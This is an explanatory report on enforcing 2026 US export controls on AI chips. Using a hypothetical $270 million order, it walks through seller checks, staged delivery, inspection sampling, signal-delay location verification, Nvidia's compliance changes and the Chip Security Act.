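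*Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), from the minor outlet Bureaucracy Times, makes a related criticism of the November 2026 rule. BIS said the five countries carried a higher risk of diversion but did not set out the evidence for each one. The article also questions whether new licences will achieve much that better enforcement of the old rules would not. The criticism about evidence is strongest for Brazil, which was not involved in any of the main diversion cases. There is a good deal of public evidence for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, though much of it consists of charges that no court has decided.

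The rule exempts American companies, so if an American company and a Malaysian one build identical data centres side by side, the exporter needs a licence to supply the Malaysian company but can supply the American one by reporting the sale. BIS can investigate an American parent more easily, which is a reasonable ground for the exemption. But Janford and Hao Global were also American companies. Unless someone reads the exporters' reports, a diverter that can register a company in Florida may benefit from the exemption.

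Delays can harm honest buyers even if they eventually get their chips. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that analysts warned closer scrutiny could slow the growth of Malaysia's data centres. Checks also burden small orders more than large ones. If an ownership search and a site visit cost $50,000, that is 0.02% of the price of 1,000 servers at $270,000 each, but almost a fifth of the price of one. A university in a poor country that wants a single server would feel the cost far more than Firebird or G42. The AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders would have spared it most of this burden.

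The best reply to the objection is that sellers can check the site and the customer, whatever the country. Avellar and Grunewald divide such checks into where the chips are, who has them and what they are used for. An Armenian company with a power contract and known investors would do well on all three, but a Florida estate agent ordering 400 AI chips would not. A seller could still use the country to decide which orders to examine first, and an honest buyer could clear itself by passing the checks.

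This works only if the checks are equally available everywhere, which they are not. Ownership searches rely heavily on public company records, and some countries publish very few, so an honest company there can look as if it is hiding something. Independent auditors could fill part of the gap by examining the company's own documents and visiting its site. But BIS has no system for accrediting them, and Avellar and Grunewald think BIS's budget is too small to do the work alone. Until that changes, a buyer in a country with poor records will probably have to offer more evidence than its competitors elsewhere, such as bank statements, electricity bills and regular access for inspectors.

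## What chip makers and server sellers do when an order looks wrong

A seller can settle most doubts about an order by asking for evidence that an honest buyer will already have, such as an electricity contract or the names of its lenders. Nvidia tightened its checks in 2026, after prosecutors brought several large smuggling cases. Researchers have proposed cheaper ways to confirm where chips are. Lawmakers and companies disagree about how far to trust sellers to check orders they profit from.

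A hypothetical order shows how the checks work together. An eight-month-old cloud company wants 1,000 servers, containing 8,000 H100s, in a country that has no large AI developers and for which AI chips need no licence. It buys them through three resellers that all order from the same distributor. At $270,000 per server, the price of the Dell machines sent to Russia, the order is worth $270 million.

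### Adding up the orders

The buyer asks one reseller for 400 servers, another for 350 and a third for 250. The distributor can link the three orders if it requires resellers to pass on the end user's name and the delivery address. If the buyer also went to other distributors, Nvidia or a server builder that supplies them all would have to link the orders.

The buyer may have split the order for an innocent reason, since a new company might not get enough credit from a single reseller. The distributor can ask the buyer for a signed list of all its open orders and ask Nvidia to compare the list with its own records. If the two match, the doubt is settled. If the buyer left out an order, the distributor would have a good reason to stop.

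An order's size alone can trigger an inspection, as it did with the $120 million order mentioned in the section on front companies. A broker who called himself William arranged that order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. Epoch AI quotes a news report that the inspection was mandatory and that Nvidia's staff "wanted to ensure that the costly equipment was properly installed". Engineers checking the installation may not ask who owns the building. Epoch AI counts William's 2,400 chips among those diverted to China, so the inspection apparently did not prevent the diversion.

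A trigger of this kind has to apply to an order's combined total. If Nvidia's threshold were $120 million, none of the three parts of the invented order would reach it, because the largest is worth $108 million. The whole order is worth more than twice the threshold.

Competing distributors may not want to show each other their customer lists, and competition law may limit what they can share. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS add up each buyer's purchases instead. Exporters would upload a know-your-customer report for every buyer of more than a set number of chips in 12 months. BIS's software would compare the reports with shipment records and flag any buyer that had crossed the threshold without a report.

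### Past purchases and future customers

Suppose sellers have delivered 60 AI servers to the whole country in the past two years, and the new order is nearly 17 times as large. Nvidia and the distributor have these figures, but can't tell from them whether the servers will be diverted, because the order could be for the country's first large data centre.

The seller learns more by asking who will rent the chips. A cloud company that has borrowed $270 million has probably shown its lenders some signed contracts, and it can show them to the seller too. If the hypothetical buyer has customers for 2,000 chips and hopes to find others for the remaining 6,000, its plan is risky but not unusual. The seller should call a few of the customers, and because most of the chips don't have customers yet, it has a reason to deliver the order in stages.

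In 2026, Nvidia reportedly vetted customers across Asia by sending staff to data centres, verifying contracts and interviewing end users. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*, which summarises a Financial Times report, describes a "whitelist" of verified companies less than half as long as the earlier list of authorised customers. *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that the vetting was tougher in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. Japan has plenty of real demand for AI chips, so Nvidia was evidently not judging customers only by their country's demand.

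Nvidia cut half of its Asian customers, but some of them may not have been diverters. They may have lacked the right documents or had no staff to answer Nvidia's questions. Under a whitelist, a customer that Nvidia cannot verify no longer gets chips by default. Nvidia has to keep the list up to date, though, because a verified company can acquire new owners or customers. In October, American officials reportedly still saw gaps in Nvidia's checks (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse*).

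### Owners, end user and certificate

The reseller next has to find out who controls the buyer. Avellar and Grunewald say it should collect the buyer's registration number, every parent company and the percentage it owns, the directors and main shareholders, the intended use, and the address where the chips will run. The reseller then compares the names with US government lists of restricted parties. Commercial screening services can do much of this automatically, but they miss owners who are not in their data.

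The invented buyer belongs to a holding company in a country that keeps shareholders' names private, so the reseller cannot find the real owners in public records. The buyer's bank probably knows who they are, because banks have to identify owners, and the buyer can authorise it to confirm their names. If the ultimate parent is Chinese, the sale needs a licence wherever the servers go. If the buyer will not name its owners, the reseller should not ship.

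An end-user certificate puts the answers in writing. BIS suggests that sellers also ask a new customer for its business licence and a promise to pass the American export requirements on to its own customers. It advises them to look for small inconsistencies, such as a telephone number from a different country than the supposed end user's. But a seller cannot tell from a certificate whether the buyer is lying. The Wire China reported that the owner of Hao Global, the Houston company that pleaded guilty to smuggling, falsely told the computer maker Lenovo that its end user was an AI company in Thailand.

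### Power, space and a visit before delivery

The invented order needs about 12.8 MW, as calculated in the first section. The buyer names a data centre with 5 MW available, enough for about 390 servers, and says a second hall will open in seven months. The seller should get the buyer's permission to ask the electricity company directly whether it has agreed to supply that hall, and from what date, because a copy of a contract is easier to fake than an answer from the company. The data centre's owner can confirm the lease and how much of the power it has promised to other tenants.

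A visit before delivery can show how much of the second hall has been built. If the site is still an empty field, the seven-month estimate is too optimistic, although the reason could be bad planning rather than diversion. The seller has to visit again a year later to check where the servers are.

### Releasing the servers in stages

Since the second hall is uncertain, the seller can deliver the order in stages. It ships 100 servers first, then another 290 to fill the existing hall once the first 100 are running. It holds the remaining 610 until the second hall has power. If the buyer diverts the first delivery, the loss is $27 million of hardware instead of $270 million.

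Before each new release, the seller checks that the previous servers are installed and in use, because a buyer that installed the first delivery may still divert a later one. One hundred working servers should raise the site's electricity use by about 1.3 MW, which the utility's meter will show.

Lenovo divided an order from Hao Global in this way, though possibly for commercial reasons. The Wire China reports that Hao Global ordered 300 baseboards, the circuit boards that hold a server's AI chips, for $55.6 million. They carried 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. The companies agreed on three transactions, starting with 32 baseboards, holding 256 chips or about 11% of the total, that Hao Global would collect in February 2025. Hao Global's owner tried to export chips that month, but the order never reached its destination.

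Under staged release, an honest buyer such as the invented company has to pay for a partly empty hall and may lose customers who want 8,000 chips at once. The seller has to store the finished servers or offer them to someone else. Other buyers are easy to find when chips are scarce, but when chips are plentiful, a rival may win the original sale by promising to deliver everything immediately.

### Counting after delivery

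After delivery, an inspector can check a random sample instead of all 8,000 chips. If a share *m* of the chips is missing and the inspector asks to see *n* of them, the chance that at least one of those *n* is missing is 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ. With 10% missing and a sample of 30, that is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%.

The inspector has to choose the serial numbers from the seller's shipping records, because a sample taken from the racks would never include a missing chip. Avellar and Grunewald add that inspectors should confirm that the equipment works and check the identity of the people who show them around.

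### Refusing, applying for a licence or reporting

Suppose the utility in the invented case has never heard of the second hall. The seller can cancel the last 610 servers, but it should also make sure that other distributors hear of its refusal, because the buyer may try one of them next. Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia's hardware after Nvidia stopped selling to it, although, according to Stanciuc, Nvidia's lawyer told a White House official that Nvidia had cut Megaspeed off.

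The seller can also apply for a licence, which leaves the decision to BIS, or report what it has found to BIS. BIS can compare the report with other companies' exports and warn those companies. A report is most useful if the seller sends it before the buyer finds another supplier. It should include the documents the buyer supplied, because the same address or director may appear in another case.

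Sometimes companies stop selling to a whole region. Nvidia halted chip shipments to Southeast Asia in late November 2026, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia* (2026). *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) adds that Dell, Super Micro and other server makers were told to suspend deliveries to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia, four of the five countries where BIS had just introduced licence requirements. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule allowed some shipments already in transit to continue for 30 days, so most new orders would have had to wait for a licence anyway. A halt prevents mistakes while companies work out the new requirements, but it treats customers with clean records the same as those under investigation.

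Much less is public about how Dell, the large distributors or Nvidia's rival AMD handle individual doubtful orders. The defendants in Singapore allegedly deceived Dell, among other suppliers, about the end user, so Dell evidently collects statements about who will use its servers. The case does not show whether Dell visited the sites.

### Nvidia's new posts and monitoring software

In his testimony of 3 December 2026, Huang said that Nvidia had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and that its board had set up a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee. The chief security officer will report directly to Huang. The committee could be valuable if compliance staff can go to it when they object to a shipment the sales department wants to make. Huang did not say whether the chief compliance officer can block a sale alone, and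 it is too early to judge the changes by their results.

He also told the senators that Nvidia had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence, software meant to help detect and prevent smuggling. Data centre operators who choose to use it install a small program that reports on the condition of their chips. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) points out that operators can switch the program off or remove it.

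The software can still help if the seller makes installing it a condition of delivery. Otherwise, the customers most likely to install it are those that aren't diverting chips. In the hypothetical order, the first 100 servers contain 800 chips, all of which should appear in the system within a few weeks. If only 500 do, the seller can ask about the other 300 before it ships more servers. The cause may be technical, but the buyer has to find and explain it.

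### Comparing the ways to verify chips

Avellar and Grunewald rated checks that the American government or companies could introduce within about a year. A "high" rating means that state-backed organisations, commercial buyers using shell companies, and brokers that exist to supply forbidden customers would all find the check difficult to defeat. The ratings are based on the researchers' judgement rather than experiments.

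| Method | What happens | Effectiveness | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | A reviewer follows a sample of chips through invoices, waybills and warehouse receipts | Low | The papers record what companies declared |
| On-site inspection | Inspectors compare serial numbers with records | High | Needs travel, staff and access |
| Video inspection | Fixed cameras or a guided live tour show the equipment | Medium | Gives less certainty than a visit |
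| Random return requests | The owner sends selected chips to an American office within a day or two | High | Needs a registry and trained staff |
| Signal delay | The time a chip takes to reply limits how far away it can be | High | Works only once the chip is running |
| Customer checks, and audits of them | A seller investigates the buyer, and an auditor reviews its work | Medium | Says little about what happens after the sale |
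| Comparing use with business | A reviewer asks whether the buyer's business needs the chips | Low | A buyer can choose a plausible business |

Document checks are inexpensive, and Avellar and Grunewald think language models could do much of the reading. In the invented order, a reviewer would check that the invoice, the air waybill and the data centre's receipt all list 100 servers. The method works best against careless exporters. Checking gets much harder once a foreign reseller owns the servers, because American investigators may be unable to get the next set of papers.

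Video costs less than sending inspectors abroad. On a guided video tour, the auditor tells staff where to walk and which rack to open, while fixed cameras can watch a site between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses sealed cameras to monitor nuclear material. In the 1980s, its inspections concentrated on the facilities that Iraq had declared and missed the country's secret weapons programme. The IAEA later began to use a much wider range of information about each country. AI chip inspectors could make the same mistake if they counted the machines at a declared data centre without asking how many the company had bought.

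### Random return requests

Under a system of random return requests, BIS would keep a registry of chip serial numbers and owners, choose some chips at random, and tell their owners to send them within 24 to 48 hours to the nearest American embassy or consulate for inspection. The short deadline makes it hard to retrieve a chip from another country. BIS could lend the owner a replacement while it has the chip.

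A few requests are enough if many chips are gone. Suppose the 37% of Megaspeed's chips that Nvidia had not counted at its data centres had all left the country. By the formula above, five requests would have had a 90% chance of including at least one of them. But if those chips were in a local warehouse, Megaspeed could have returned every one on time, because the method tests only whether a chip is still in the country, not whether anyone is using it.

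Avellar and Grunewald argue that owners would hardly notice the extra work, because data centres replace faulty chips anyway. One American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 Nvidia chips a year. At that rate, the invented buyer would replace 36 of its 8,000 chips a year, so five annual requests would add about 14% to that work. Fifty requests, which would help find a small loss, would more than double it. The embassies would also need secure storage and people who can recognise a genuine chip, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

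### Locating a chip by signal delay

Signal delay can show roughly how far away a chip could be, because no message travels faster than light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a short message. The chip signs its reply with a unique secret key, and the landmark measures how long the exchange takes. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the exchange takes one millisecond, the chip can be at most about 100 km away, since the signal travels both ways.

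A landmark in Singapore could therefore easily distinguish a chip in southern Malaysia from one in Hong Kong. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. If a reply takes four milliseconds, the chip is within 400 km and cannot be in China.

A slow reply is harder to interpret because the data centre's own computers and the public internet both add varying delays. A reply after 30 milliseconds could come from Hong Kong or from a busy network in Kuala Lumpur. Landmarks close to the data centres reduce this problem. But where a permitted site is near the Chinese border, as in northern Vietnam, even a fairly quick reply may not show which side of the border the chip is on.

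Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip's internal software would cost under $1 million to develop and that a network of landmarks would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Even $12.5 million is less than 5% of the price of the invented order and about 0.01% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2025. Developers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is working on its own, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. A determined operator can try to falsify the result, so a good reply is strong evidence of a chip's location but not proof.

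The method doesn't work before installation, because a chip in a crate has no electricity or network connection and can't respond. If a server spends six weeks in transit and three months in a warehouse, its chips can't be checked for more than four months. Super Micro's customer allegedly sent its servers on to China before they were installed.

A seller could reduce the blind spot by setting a deadline for each chip's first response. If the first 800 chips in the hypothetical order arrive in March and the buyer promises to switch them on by May, any chip that still has not responded in June needs an explanation or a visit. Someone could still take the chips in March, but the deadline limits how long the loss can go unnoticed. With staged release, the other 7,200 chips would not have shipped yet.

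### Checking who uses the chips

None of these location methods would detect a Chinese company that rents the invented buyer's chips over the internet. To detect this, the seller would need the buyer's billing and usage records. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much computing each cloud customer has received, calculated from the number and speed of the chips it rented, how long it had them and how heavily it used them. Customers can spread their work over several cloud companies, so the auditors would also have to exchange information, as banks do to detect fraud.

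The licensing rule of November 2026 makes such records much more important. It limits the computing capacity that a customer can use at one time, rather than the total work done over months, so an auditor has to know how many chips a customer could use on its busiest day as well as how many hours it paid for.

A cloud company could stay within Nvidia's 49% limit on Chinese business, described in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026), and still break the new rule. If the invented buyer rented 49% of its chips to Chinese companies, they would be renting 3,920 H100s, about five times the rule's threshold.

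### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would order the Commerce Department to require location verification for exported AI chips, using techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law. Signal delay would be one way to comply. The bill has support from both parties, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. It had not become law by September, when Avellar and Grunewald published their comparison. It must pass the full House and the Senate before going to the president.

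Nvidia has objected to controls built into its hardware. In an August 2025 blog post, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that hidden access or a remote "kill switch" would give hackers a way into important computer systems and damage trust in American technology. He distinguished such features from optional software that the owner controls. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to worry, because China's internet regulator had summoned the company a few days earlier to ask whether the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, contained a backdoor.

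The objection is much stronger against a kill switch than against location verification, because a chip can sign a reply without letting anyone turn it off or read its data. Any new function can contain security flaws, so independent experts should examine the design. Still, Nvidia's work on its own location software suggests that the company considers the risk manageable. The main remaining disagreement is whether customers should be able to refuse verification. Optional software protects the owner's control, but the owners who would decline it are the ones the American government most wants to learn about.

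### Can sellers police their own orders?

At the Senate hearing, committee chairman Tim Scott asked whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", according to Hendrix's transcript. Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of risking national security to increase Nvidia's profits. Huang said that Nvidia invests heavily in compliance, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that companies and the government must work together.

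The senators are worried because a seller that considered only profit and penalties would ship a suspicious order. Suppose the invented order would bring Nvidia a gross profit of $150 million and the chance of diversion is 29%, as in the first section's example. American law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of a transaction, or $540 million here. If the government discovered and punished a quarter of diverted orders, the expected penalty would be 0.29 × 0.25 × $540 million, or about $39 million, which is much less than the profit.

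Companies have more to lose than the fine, as the fall in Super Micro's share price showed, and executives can go to prison. A seller also loses little revenue by refusing an order if another buyer wants the same chips. But these reasons to refuse are weaker when the sale goes through intermediaries because, as Avellar and Grunewald explain, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a reseller resells the chips unless they knew about the diversion.

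Outside auditors could make the decision less dependent on the seller. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit the auditors, so that it could withdraw approval from firms that do poor work. Local auditors would know which company records are reliable and could visit a data centre at short notice. But an auditor that the seller chooses and pays has a reason to please the seller. BIS could avoid this by assigning auditors itself and charging the exporter a fee.

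With more funding, BIS could do more of the work directly. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal 2027, less than a fifth of what Super Micro's suspicious customer spent on servers in two years. Avellar and Grunewald think that even this would leave the agency with too few resources for its duties, and they also criticise its outdated technology. However large its budget, BIS would still need other governments' cooperation to inspect sites abroad. The accusations that senior officials interfered in the Megaspeed case show that a public agency can come under pressure too.

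Sellers will still have to do the early checks, because they receive the order and can question the buyer before anything ships. The case for using outside auditors is strongest once the hypothetical seller has found a 5 MW site, a second hall without a confirmed power supply and owners it cannot name. An auditor assigned by BIS could contact the utility and the bank, visit the site and decide whether the remaining 610 servers should ship, and would lose no money by refusing.
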